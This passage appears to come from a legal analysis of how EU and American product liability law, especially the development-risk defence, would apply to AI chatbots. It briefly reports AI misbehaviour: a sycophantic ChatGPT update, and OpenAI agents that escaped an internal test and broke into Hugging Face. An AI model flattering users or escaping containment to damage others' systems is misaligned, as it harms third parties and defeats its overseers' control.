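Ireland kept the defence for all products, and the public paid for one major failure. Many Irish women caught hepatitis C from blood products that a state agency had supplied. They did not sue under the product liability statute, mainly because no reliable test for the virus existed until 1991 and the agency could have pleaded the defence. The government set up a tribunal in 1996 to handle their compensation claims. An English judge later rejected the defence on similar facts, so Irish lawyers may have overestimated the agency's chance of succeeding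 with it.

### What has to be undiscoverable

The Commission sued the United Kingdom over its version of the defence. The test in the British statute was whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect", and the Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence, since a maker could point to the normal precautions in its industry. The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) because British judges had to interpret the statute in line with the directive, and no British court had yet done otherwise.

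The court used the case to define the defence narrowly. The maker's own knowledge and its competitors' usual practice are irrelevant. The law presumes that a maker had the most advanced knowledge that existed and was accessible when the product went into circulation.

Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, said that a maker loses the defence if even one isolated researcher has warned of the danger, because the risk is then no longer unforeseeable. He made an exception for research that had no realistic chance of reaching the maker, such as a study in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. Lawyers in Greece were stricter, and would deny the defence to a maker that had missed a Japanese-language article.

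An English judge later suggested that unpublished research inside a company's laboratory would be a better modern example of inaccessible knowledge. This exception could be large for AI, because developers hold much of what is known about how their models fail. If one developer discovers a fault and doesn't disclose it, another could still plead that nobody outside that company could have known. The developer that found the fault should not be able to use this defence, or the law would reward it for not publishing.

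The same judge, Michael Burton, decided the leading case on dangers that people know about but cannot detect. In *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (High Court of Justice, 2001), 114 people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions they received from March 1988 onwards. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried a hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B. For much of the period they could not tell which blood was infected, because scientists had not yet identified the virus or had no test for it. The blood authority argued that the defence covered it because it could not have found the infection in the particular bags it supplied.

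Burton disagreed. He held that the defence covers only unknown problems. Once a defect is known to exist, however rare, a producer that continues to supply the product does so at its own risk, even if it can't tell which items are affected. He applied this to a public service that had no choice about supplying hospitals, and said it should have accepted responsibility for the injuries "by insurance or otherwise". Compensation came to an estimated £6 million or more, according to Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment*.

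Germany's highest civil court had reached a similar result in 1995, after a bottle of mineral water exploded because of a crack that no inspection could have revealed. The danger of reusable bottles for fizzy drinks was already known, so the maker could not use the defence. The judges held that it covers risks nobody knows about, not known risks that a maker cannot avoid.

By contrast, a Dutch court accepted the defence in *Scholten v Foundation Sanquin of Blood Supply* (1999). A patient had received blood from a donor who had caught HIV too recently for the normal test to detect it. The Amsterdam court found the blood defective but excused the supplier because a more sensitive test was not yet practical for screening. Burton was unpersuaded, and noted that it was unclear whether anyone had put the argument from the German case to the Dutch court. None of these national rulings binds courts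 in other countries, but the English and German reasoning fits the European court's narrow reading better.

A maker can still escape liability for a known danger if the public also knows of it and accepts it, as with alcohol, because the product is then as safe as people are entitled to expect. A developer would no doubt cite its notices that a chatbot makes mistakes. Those notices might cover a wrong date in a history essay, but they are much less likely to cover a lethal dose of a common medicine, especially if the chatbot states it confidently.

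### Four states of knowledge

These rulings make it useful to distinguish four kinds of failure. A failure is known if accessible work describes it, even if nobody can predict which item or conversation it will affect. It is suspected if someone has raised it on reasonable grounds but nobody has confirmed it. It is discoverable at a cost if nobody has raised it but existing methods would have found it. It is undiscoverable if no existing method would have found it.

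The danger of thalidomide was at least suspected by December 1961, when the doctor William McBride suggested in *The Lancet* that the drug was causing malformations. Testing could probably have revealed it earlier, since Izquierdo Grau writes that the company had run no clinical trials on animals or people. The development-risk defence, which the disaster led to, may therefore not have excused the company.

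Tesauro's view that one isolated warning is enough to make a risk known would be hard on AI developers. Researchers have published worries about almost every way a model might go wrong, and a court that counted each of them would treat very few risks as unknown. But some of these warnings are too vague to help anyone find a defect, and a court could fairly disregard those.

The hardest cases are those where discovering the fault was possible but expensive. Article 7(e) sets no limit on cost. Suppose that, for the chatbot with the rare dosage fault, each test conversation takes $5 of a doctor's time to mark. Marking the 6 million ordinary conversations needed to be fairly sure of catching the fault would cost $30 million. If the developer replayed only dosage conversations, it would need 12,000, which would cost $60,000 to mark. The developer could have run either test with existing methods.

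If courts ignore the cost of testing, hardly any failure of a model is undiscoverable, because a developer can run its model as often as it likes before release. If they consider cost, they have to ask how much testing a reasonable developer would pay for, which is close to the negligence test that the Commission had accused Britain of adopting. The law professor Jane Stapleton argued in 1994 that the directive rarely holds manufacturers to more than negligence anyway. Burton thought his ruling had proved her too pessimistic, but his case concerned a known danger, so he did not have to decide how much a manufacturer should spend looking for an unknown one.

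Some AI harms would be undiscoverable under any interpretation of the defence. For example, if children who talk to chatbots every day for ten years turn out to have trouble forming friendships, no test before release could have revealed it. Long-delayed harms like this resemble the medical disasters the drafters had in mind much more than a chatbot's wrong answer does.

The real cases arose outside the EU, so no European court is likely to decide them under the directive, but they show how the categories work.

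| Failure | State of knowledge when it happened | Would the defence work? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery update (April 2025) | Known as a type of failure, and suspected in this version | No |
| Adam Raine's death (April 2025) | Known, on the family's account; discoverable at a cost, on a view kinder to OpenAI | Probably not |
| Hugging Face break-in (July 2026) | Known or at least suspected | Would not arise |
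| Rare dangerous dose (invented) | Medical errors known; this fault discoverable at a cost | Disputed |

OpenAI would struggle to use the defence for the flattery update, because its own principles discouraged sycophancy before the release. But most affected users would have no claim under the directive anyway. It covers death, personal injury and damage to property for private use, and someone who resigned because a chatbot encouraged them to has lost only income.

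The Raine case is less clear. OpenAI had written instructions about users at risk of self-harm, so it knew of the general danger. It could argue that nobody yet understood how safeguards weaken over months of conversation. But it could have simulated such conversations with methods it already had.

Hugging Face would lose under the directive for a different reason. OpenAI had not put the agents into circulation when they escaped from its internal test, and the directive does not hold a maker liable for a product it never supplied. It also excludes damage to business property. Hugging Face would have to rely on ordinary negligence or computer-access law, however much OpenAI knew.

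### The argument for the defence

The argument for the defence begins with fairness. Nobody could have known of the danger, so the maker did nothing wrong, and it seems harsh to make it pay. The directive's preamble appeals to this idea when it calls for a "fair apportionment of risk" between the maker and the injured person. But the injured person did nothing wrong either and could not have known more than the maker, and it was the maker that chose to sell the product and earned money from it. The preamble also calls liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology, so the maker's innocence cannot be enough to justify the defence.

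Making companies pay for unknown dangers gives them more reason to look for those dangers. Companies produce much of the knowledge about their own products, and Tesauro pointed out that a maker can protect itself by spending more on research. If knowledge were fixed, liability for unknowable dangers would cost money without preventing any accidents, because the threat of damages can make a company more careful only about dangers it can recognise.

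The defence's effect may depend on the industry, as Calderini and Cantamessa argued from economic theory in *The Economic Impact of Development Risk Clause*. If a monopoly or a group of colluding companies produces the relevant knowledge, the defence gives them a reason to stop it from advancing, because they lose the defence once a danger becomes discoverable. Competing companies have more reason to keep learning. Frontier AI has features of both. A few developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, but they compete intensely and outside researchers test their products.

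Calderini and Cantamessa also considered fast-moving industries that improve safety through repeated rounds of customer feedback, which fairly describes iterative deployment. They expected the defence to encourage such companies to innovate fast without waiting for feedback, and expected companies without it to slow down to the pace at which feedback arrived. Economists have since modelled the choice between testing and release more formally, but even this simple version gives a reason to doubt that liability for unknown failures can only do harm.

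The third premise is that insurers cannot price a danger that nobody has identified. *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause* (Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues, 2004), a study funded by the European Commission, concluded that removing the defence would raise insurance costs in some industries and that insurers would not cover the industries with the greatest development risks. Yet it also found that insurance rates did not differ between countries that had implemented the directive differently, possibly because companies sell throughout the EU and buy one policy for all of it.

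Even if no insurer will cover the maker, somebody still bears the loss. Patients can often get cover more easily than makers can, because a health insurer pays for a hospital stay without knowing which product caused it. But most health policies do not replace years of lost earnings. Lawmakers can also make the maker's risk easier to price by capping it. The directive lets countries set a cap of no less than 70 million units of account on a maker's total liability for injuries from one defect.

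Finally, supporters of the defence say that innovation would suffer without it. Alaimo and colleagues predicted that companies would make more small improvements and improve their production methods, but attempt fewer radical innovations and do less basic research. Their survey and case studies supported this prediction, but they admitted that sound evidence was very hard to collect. Courts had rarely considered the defence, settlements were confidential, and Finland and Luxembourg were too small to compare with the rest of the EU. The survey evidence largely shows what companies believed they would do, and companies have an interest in saying that liability would make them cut back.

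The study recommended keeping the defence, on the view that it helped balance consumer protection against innovation, and adding funds to compensate people it leaves without a claim. As an alternative, it suggested denying the defence to makers that had been negligent in assessing or reducing unknown risks. The Commission took the study into account in its 2006 review, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Third Report on the Product Liability Directive*, and the defence stayed. The negligence condition deserves more attention for AI, because a court could ask whether a developer had tested long conversations, without having to decide whether anyone in the world could have discovered the failure.

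### Releasing a model to find its faults

Iterative deployment raises an objection to the defence that its drafters did not have to consider. A developer that releases a model partly to find its faults foresees that it has some. If a producer that knows of a risk supplies the product at its own risk, as Burton held, then such a developer should not be able to use the defence at all.

The blood case supports this more than one might expect. The blood authority did not know which bags were dangerous, and for part of the period nobody had identified the virus. Doctors knew the disease mainly by its effects and called it non-A, non-B hepatitis. The authority kept supplying blood knowing that some patients would fall ill, much as a developer releases a model knowing that some conversations will go wrong. Burton's reasons also fit a developer quite well. He wanted the law to make compensation easier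 to get, and he thought a producer that goes ahead despite a known risk should provide for the injuries in advance. A developer has more freedom than the blood authority had, because no hospital depends on it to release a model on a particular day.

Izquierdo Grau reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that unpredictability is an implicit risk of any product containing AI, so a maker cannot call it unknown. His main example is the self-driving car. Its decisions draw on data from a whole fleet, which makes them easier to anticipate. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that people use for almost anything.

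The wording of Article 7(e) is the main obstacle to denying the defence to a developer that expected only "some failures". The defence depends on whether existing knowledge made it possible to discover the existence of "the defect", which means the one that caused the injury. Burton treated the defect as a general feature of the blood supply, but he still had a particular defect in mind, infection with hepatitis. The authority knew what the illness was, how patients caught it and roughly what it did to them. A developer that expects "some failures" has no such knowledge of the defect, and can't use the expectation to find it.

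The objection would also make the defence almost useless. Any sensible company that launches a new medicine or machine expects a few problems to turn up later. If that expectation counted as knowledge of the defect, only a company that thought its product was perfect could use the defence. The governments that fought over Article 7(e) for years, and then gave each country the right to opt out, cannot have intended that.

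The outcome therefore depends on how broadly the defect is described. Every failure is known if the description is as broad as "the chatbot sometimes gives wrong answers", and almost every failure is new if it is as narrow as "the chatbot doubles the dose of this medicine when a user gives a child's weight in stones". The description in the blood case lay between these extremes. A workable rule would be to count a danger as known once people can describe it well enough to look for it, warn about it or estimate its cost. "Dangerous advice about medicines" passes that test because a developer could use it to choose which 12,000 conversations to replay, whereas "something we haven't thought of" is too vague to pass.

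On this approach the release-to-learn argument fails as a general rule, but it matters less than it seems, because researchers have already described most of the types of failure that developers now meet, including flattery, bad medical advice and agents that get around restrictions. The defence would apply only to the first appearance of a new type of failure, and it would leave the first victims without compensation.

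Under the 1985 directive, the development-risk defence could also apply to claims by some people injured much later, because it depends on what was known when the maker put the product into circulation. If a company sold a toaster in March and scientists discovered its defect in June, a buyer injured in December could still face the defence, and would then have to show that the company was negligent in failing to warn or recall. That may be tolerable for a toaster, which the maker cannot alter after selling it, but it is much harder to justify for a chatbot that the developer runs on its own computers and could have corrected in July.

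## How the EU's 2024 product liability rules treat AI models that keep changing

A developer can correct a chatbot long after releasing it, and the EU's new product liability rules reflect this. Under the 1985 directive, a maker could use the development-risk defence if nobody could have discovered the defect by the day of supply. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the defect must also have stayed undiscoverable for as long as the maker kept control of the product. A developer that runs a model on its own computers may never give up control, so the defence is much weaker for such a model than it used to be. Even so, the first people harmed by an undiscoverable defect will probably go without compensation in most of the EU.

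The new directive originally covered products supplied after December 9, 2026, while the old one governed those supplied before that date. Neither would have covered a product supplied on December 9, so the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) moved the new directive's start a day earlier.

Chatbots already on the market therefore stay under the old rules for now. According to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day, any later update may bring an older product under the new rules. But under the recitals (numbered paragraphs that explain the articles) of the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), only a substantial modification does so. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if the maker's first risk assessment did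 not foresee it, it alters the product's performance, purpose or type, and it makes the product riskier or dangerous in a new way. A small adjustment to a chatbot's tone would rarely qualify, but replacing the model behind it with a much more capable one probably would. Developers do that often enough that most users should soon come under the new rules.

### Software, services and information

Article 4 lists software as a product, and it makes no difference whether a program runs on the user's device or through the cloud, or whether the user pays for it. The recitals give AI systems as an example of software and treat their developers as manufacturers, so OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would be unlikely to succeed in an EU court. If a developer has no base in the EU, injured people can also claim from whoever imports its product or acts as its authorised representative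 there.

A deployer can be a manufacturer too. If the bookkeeping company sells an assistant under its own name, it is the manufacturer of the assistant, and the developer of the underlying model is the manufacturer of a component. Someone harmed by a defect in the model can claim the whole loss from either company. The companies can agree between themselves on who pays in the end, but neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

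The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small open-source model as a hobby is not liable under it. If a company builds the student's model into a paid app, the company is liable for the model's faults. Software that a company gives away in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial. It is less clear how courts will treat a company that publishes a model free of charge to attract customers to its other services.

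The hardest issue for chatbots is information, which is not a product under recital 13. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a written opinion for the German parliament, law professor Gerhard Wagner concluded that product liability does not cover a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice, even when it injures someone. He relied on a 2021 European Court of Justice judgment about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

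If Wagner is right, the patient in the rare-failure case has no claim under the directive, and the Raine family's claim would be in doubt if they lived in the EU. Wagner's main reason is that courts must weigh freedom of information against other rights, and a test for defective products is a poor way to do that. This argument is strong for insults and false rumours but weaker when a program doubles a dose, although a developer worried about liability might make its chatbot refuse useful medical questions as well.

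A chatbot produces each sentence by running software, unlike a newspaper, which prints text that a person wrote. Recital 13 recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution", and its examples of mere information are items such as e-books and media files. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. On this view, the defect is in the model, and the bad answer is only a result of it. The recitals support this view better than Wagner's, but the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

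### How courts judge a product that changes

A product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, the circumstances courts consider now include the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release, and the moment it left the manufacturer's control, if that was later than its release. If a chatbot becomes dangerous months after release, the developer therefore cannot insist that the court judge it as it was when released.

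Under the directive, a manufacturer has control of a product while it supplies or approves updates or other changes, or is merely able to supply updates. The developer of a hosted chatbot therefore has control for as long as the service runs. A downloaded model is harder to classify. The developer can publish a corrected version, which looks like an ability to supply updates, but it cannot make anyone install that version. Recital 51 would excuse the developer for harm that results from the owner's failure to install an available update.

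Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked lawmakers in its response *Stellungnahme Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025) to specify that a maker's control over software ends, at the latest, when the maker discontinues it. The bill that the German government sent to parliament in February 2026 does not specify this. Under the bill, a company that stopped selling an app in 2028 might still be in control of it in 2035, because it could still release a patch.

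Warning users that a chatbot makes mistakes will not help the developer much, since under recital 31 a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. The recital also counts some misuse as foreseeable use, including the predictable behaviour of children. This would weaken the argument OpenAI made against the Raine family, that a teenager had misused the product. A court could still reduce damages if the injured person was partly at fault.

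Under the old rules, a product was not defective merely because a better one came out later. The 2024 rules extend this to updates, so OpenAI's withdrawal of the update that made ChatGPT overly flattering would not, by itself, have decided a case against it.

### What a developer can still plead

Under the 1985 directive, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it supplied the product. If a shop stored a toaster in a damp cellar and the wiring rusted, the toaster's maker was not liable. Article 11 of the 2024 directive keeps this defence but removes it where the maker still has control over the product and the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. If a developer's update makes a harmless chatbot sycophantic, the developer can no longer escape liability by showing that the original version was not defective.

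The exception in Article 11(2) does not affect the separate development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e). If an update contains a fault that nobody could have discovered, the developer cannot argue that the product was sound at first, but it can still argue that the fault was undiscoverable.

Under Article 11(1)(e), the defence depends on knowledge at the time of release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Law firms' summaries often leave out the second part, which is the main change. Covington's survey (2025, last updated August 2026) described the defence as depending on knowledge "at the time of marketing", and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) likewise refers to knowledge at the time of release.

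In other respects the standard is the one that the European court set in 1997.

### Who recovers when a fault appears after release

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot on day 0 with a fault in its advice about medicines, and a court accepts that nobody could have discovered the fault by then. A doctor reports the first injury on day 20, and the developer finishes correcting the model on day 35. Following the chatbot's advice, Anna takes a dangerous dose on day 10 and Ben takes one on day 28. Carla takes one on day 50, on the advice of a health app whose maker licensed a copy of the model and has not yet installed the correction.

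The table assumes that courts accept chatbot advice as covered by product liability under both directives.

| Patient | Injured | 1985 directive | 2024 directive | Country without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Day 10 | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Ben | Day 28 | No, unless the developer was negligent | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Day 50 | No, unless a company was negligent | Yes, at least from the app's maker | Yes |

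The new rules help Ben most. Previously he would have had to show that 15 days was too long for the correction, or that the developer should have warned users in the meantime. Now the developer loses the defence once the fault becomes discoverable, so Ben recovers compensation even if no company could have corrected the model faster. To be sure of owing Ben nothing, the developer would have to block questions about doses until the correction was ready.

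The number of first victims like Anna depends on how long it takes someone to connect an injury with the chatbot. The chatbot in the earlier example injured about one person every 20 days, so if doctors took 200 days to notice the pattern, there would be about ten first victims.

Anna's lawyers could argue that the fault was discoverable before day 20. The developer had records of every conversation, and some users had probably returned to the chatbot to describe their symptoms. A developer can search for such messages without knowing in advance which answers were wrong. Anna's developer might reply that scientific and technical knowledge does not include unread files, and that privacy law limits what it may read. But few sources of knowledge are more accessible to a developer than its own records. If a court accepted the lawyers' argument, the gap would shrink to the first few injuries.

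Both sides could make more extreme arguments from the wording of Article 11(1)(e). A developer could claim that the word "or" lets it choose, so it need only prove that the fault was undiscoverable on day 0. Ben would then lose, and the added words would have no effect for hosted software, which can hardly be what the lawmakers intended. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control.

Courts will probably ask what anyone could have known by the time Anna was injured, since later knowledge could not have prevented the injury. She could argue that the defence fails against her as well, because the fault came to light on day 20, while the developer still controlled the model, and so was discoverable during the period of control. But that would judge the product by what people know at trial. Lawmakers who wanted to abolish the defence for hosted software would probably have done so openly. Instead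 they kept it for products in general and set conditions for any country that wants to drop it.

Anna would have a slightly stronger claim under Germany's version. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill, assesses knowledge as of the moment the product leaves the maker's control. A hosted chatbot might not reach that moment until the developer retires it, long after the fault is widely known. Read literally, the bill would let Anna recover damages. German judges may well resist this result, because Wagner's opinion supporting the bill assumed that the defence would still protect makers from liability for faults they could not have known about.

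### Proving the defect

The injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but Article 10 requires courts to presume a defect if the maker does not disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. If a patient has saved a conversation in which a chatbot recommends a lethal dose, a court could reasonably presume a defect on the same basis.

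A court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how it works. The maker can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

These rules would help the families in the suicide cases if they could sue in the EU, but would not guarantee that they won. Recital 47 bases the presumed causal link mainly on similar cases, so a court might want to see well-established cases of this kind before presuming that a chatbot had led someone to suicide.

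The developer must prove the development-risk defence, and the defence fails if the evidence is unclear. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the developer disclose test results, complaints and incident reports, and the developer may even have to compile new documents. In Anna's case, these records might show that the first complaint arrived on day 6.

### The losses that the directive leaves out

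Only individuals, not companies, can claim, although an insurer that has paid a patient's bills may take over the patient's claim. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for business use. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, though national law may provide other remedies for these.

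Suppose the bookkeeping assistant damages a shopkeeper's computer. The shopkeeper can recover the cost of the computer if the family also uses it, because the directive excludes only property that people use exclusively for work. The rule for data is stricter and excludes any file that someone uses for work, even if they also use it privately. The shopkeeper could recover the cost of restoring deleted family photographs but not a deleted customer list. Wagner called the rule on business property absurd. If a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a private car can claim under the directive, but the owner of a delivery van in the same crash can't.

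The directive removes some old limits on compensation for the losses it covers. Under the 1985 rules, people had to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), the directive drops this threshold. Countries can also no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for one defect. Such caps had been one way to make unknown risks easier to insure. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, but people whose injuries emerge slowly have 25 years.

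The real cases happened too early for the new rules to apply, but the table shows what would happen if a newly released product failed in a similar way in the EU.

| Failure | Who could claim | Would the defence work? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery update | Users with medically recognised psychological harm, but not those who only lost income | No |
| Teenager's suicide after long conversations | The family, as far as national law allows relatives to claim | Probably not |
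| Break-in at another company | Nobody under the directive | Would not arise |
| Rare dangerous dose | The patient, if courts do not treat the advice as mere information | At most against people injured before the fault became discoverable |

The break-in also raises the question of how the directive treats products that a developer uses but doesn't sell. A person who develops a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer, and the directive applies to products that a business puts into service in the EU without selling them. If a developer ran its agents from a data centre in Ireland and they destroyed a private person's files, that person could argue that the developer had put the agents into service. The developer would reply that it was only testing them, not yet using them. Either way, Hugging Face would have no claim under the directive, because it is a company.

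### Which countries dropped the defence

Under the 1985 directive, any country could drop the defence for all products. Article 18 of the 2024 directive is more restrictive. A country that already denied the defence may continue to do so if it notifies the European Commission by December 9, 2026. A country that wants to introduce a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of product, justify it by a public interest such as health or security, and go no further than necessary. It must then wait up to six months while the Commission considers whether to issue a non-binding opinion. A country could try to deny the defence for AI chatbots in this way.

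Germany kept the defence. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, was due to vote on the government's bill on October 8, 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported its adoption that week. From December 9, the German rules cover apps, other software and AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). A separate statute still covers medicines, and the defence remains unavailable for genetically modified products.

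Wagner supported keeping the defence, partly because nobody knows of a German case in 40 years in which a manufacturer used it to escape liability. That could equally be a reason to abolish it, since manufacturers would lose little. GDV, the German insurers' association, nevertheless welcomed the decision to keep it. The past may also be a poor guide, because few products in those 40 years were released partly to find out what was wrong with them.

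Wagner also rejected excluding any further categories, arguing that liability for undiscoverable defects should apply to all manufacturers or none, and that the directive now rules out introducing it for all. But Wagner accepted that Germany is stricter about genetic engineering, whose risks are especially hard to foresee, and there is no obvious reason to treat frontier AI differently.

Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had adopted their laws by August 2026. Hungary kept the defence but limited it for medicines that patients use as instructed, according to Reed Smith. Covington lists Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden among the other countries that kept it in their laws or bills. Neither survey mentions a country that dropped it specifically for software.

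Finland is the exception, because it has never had the defence for any product. CMS's *Transposition time updates* (2026) reported that a Finnish working group published a draft law in February 2026 that continues this policy. Since software is now a product, Anna would recover damages in Finland but probably not in Germany for the same injury from the same model. Luxembourg also denied the defence for all products under the old rules, but Reed Smith had found no public sign of its new law by August. Several other countries were late too. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky.

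A country that keeps the defence can still help the first victims. Article 8 permits national compensation schemes for people who go uncompensated because nobody is liable under the directive or because the liable company is insolvent. It favours schemes that do not use public money but leaves the choice to each country. This is close to what the Commission's consultants recommended in 2004.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the British review

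In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the losses that product liability leaves out. By Wagner's account, it would have given people who sue under national tort law rights of access to evidence, and a presumption of causation linked to those rights. It could have helped a business in Hugging Face's position show how an intrusion happened, but it would not have helped Anna, who would still have had to prove that the developer was at fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law, and Wagner agreed with the withdrawal.

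The Hugging Face break-in revived the argument over AI liability. The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over it in a European Parliament debate on October 22, 2026, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, and compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

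Van Sparrentak's comparison is out of date for consumers, because from December 9 the developer of a defective chatbot is liable in much the same way as the maker of a defective charger. The comparison works better for harm to businesses and for tests before release, which the new directive mostly leaves to national law. Kokalari's answer does not address compensation, since the AI Act lets regulators supervise and fine developers, but those fines do not compensate victims.

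The disagreement partly crosses party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said that the centre-right MEP Axel Voss had also pointed to gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has maintained that the AI Act is sufficient.

Britain had already left the EU and has not adopted the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act of 1987, which implemented the 1985 directive, remains in force. In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales began reviewing whether the Act still suits modern products such as software and AI. Under the Act, what counts is the knowledge available at the time of supply, and the Act does not clearly cover software that people use over the internet. Unless Parliament changes it, a patient injured by a chatbot on day 28 may have to prove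 negligence in Manchester but will not in Munich.

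## State of the art and unavoidably unsafe products in American law

An American patient who takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice has no equivalent of the EU directive to rely on. State judges made most of American product liability law, so the same injury can lead to different results in different states. But judges across the states borrow from the Restatements, which summarise judge-made law and sometimes try to improve it. They are published by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A Restatement binds a state's courts only once they adopt it.

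### Section 402A and comment k

In 1965 the American Law Institute published section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The section makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller took all possible care and had no contract with the injured person. Almost every state adopted some form of strict liability, and most courts extended it to bystanders.

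*Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), a decision of the Supreme Court of California, recounts the American Law Institute's debate over medicines. In 1961 a member proposed exempting them from the section because strict liability might "stifle medical research and testing". William Prosser, the law professor drafting the section, agreed that the problem was real. The members voted down an exemption, and then a motion to put one in the official comments. At their next meeting they approved the section with Prosser's comment k, which has much the same effect as an exemption.

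Comment k covers "unavoidably unsafe products", which nobody can make safe with present knowledge. Its main example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which often had serious side effects but was justified because untreated rabies always kills. The maker of such a product is not strictly liable if it prepares the product properly and gives a proper warning. The comment also covers new drugs that doctors have not used long enough to be sure of their safety, as long as the experience so far justifies selling them.

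A developer could apply that last passage to iterative deployment almost word for word, since nobody knows how to build a language model that never gives a wrong answer. But comment k protects a seller that supplies a useful product with "a known but apparently reasonable risk" and warns people about it. The doctors who used the rabies vaccine knew roughly what might go wrong, while a developer cannot warn of a fault it has not noticed. Also, a chatbot that could have looked up the correct dose is not unavoidably unsafe in that respect.

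Some courts also read the comment narrowly. A 1984 Wisconsin decision limited it to drugs sold without adequate testing because of an emergency. A California appeals court required the judge to find, among other things, that the drug offered an exceptionally important benefit, although the state's highest court rejected that test in *Brown*. Few chatbots would meet either condition.

### Dangers that nobody could have known about

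Unlike the rabies vaccine, some products carry dangers that their makers cannot describe. Comment j to the same section requires a seller to warn of a danger only if it knew of it or should have discovered it with "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight". Most courts followed this rule, but New Jersey's briefly did not.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court heard claims by pipefitters, electricians and other workers who had developed lung disease after working with asbestos, some of them from the 1930s onwards. The manufacturers said that until the 1960s doctors had thought only workers in asbestos textile mills, who breathed far more of the dust, were in danger. A Texas judge had dated the industry's knowledge to the mid-1930s, but the New Jersey court assumed the manufacturers were right and ruled against them anyway. It adopted a hindsight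 test, which judges a product by what people know at trial.

The court thought that the companies and customers who benefited from asbestos should pay for the injuries, through insurance and higher prices. The manufacturers objected that nobody can price a danger that nobody has predicted, so the cost would end up in everyone's premiums. The court saw some truth in this, but preferred spreading the cost that way to leaving it with the sick workers. It added that an industry's spending on safety research helps determine what anyone knows at a given time. It also expected trials about what scientists could have known decades earlier to be expensive and to confuse juries.

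That last reason is weaker for AI. A developer can keep a copy of the model it released, and an expert can run that copy through the tests that existed on the release date, whereas nobody can go back and repeat the medical research of 1935. The two sides would still argue about whether anyone would have thought of the right test.

Two years later the same court largely gave up the hindsight test. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, had given her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child, and her teeth had turned grey. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a drug maker has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," it observed. The court did not overrule *Beshada* but limited it to the circumstances of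 that case. According to New Jersey Courts, people had come to think the earlier decision went too far.

Even under *Feldman*, a manufacturer has to prove that it could not have known of the danger. Complaints from doctors and consumers count as knowledge, as does published research, and a manufacturer may have to seek out information about how people use its product. The court also recognised that a company's knowledge can change during a single patient's treatment. Whatever Lederle could have known in 1960, it wrote to the Food and Drug Administration in November 1962 that tetracyclines, the drug family that includes Declomycin, might discolour children's teeth. It kept selling Declomycin without a warning until December 1963. The court ordered a new trial. In its view, if Carol Ann had taken Declomycin, which Lederle disputed, the company would be responsible for at least the extra damage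 done between those two dates.

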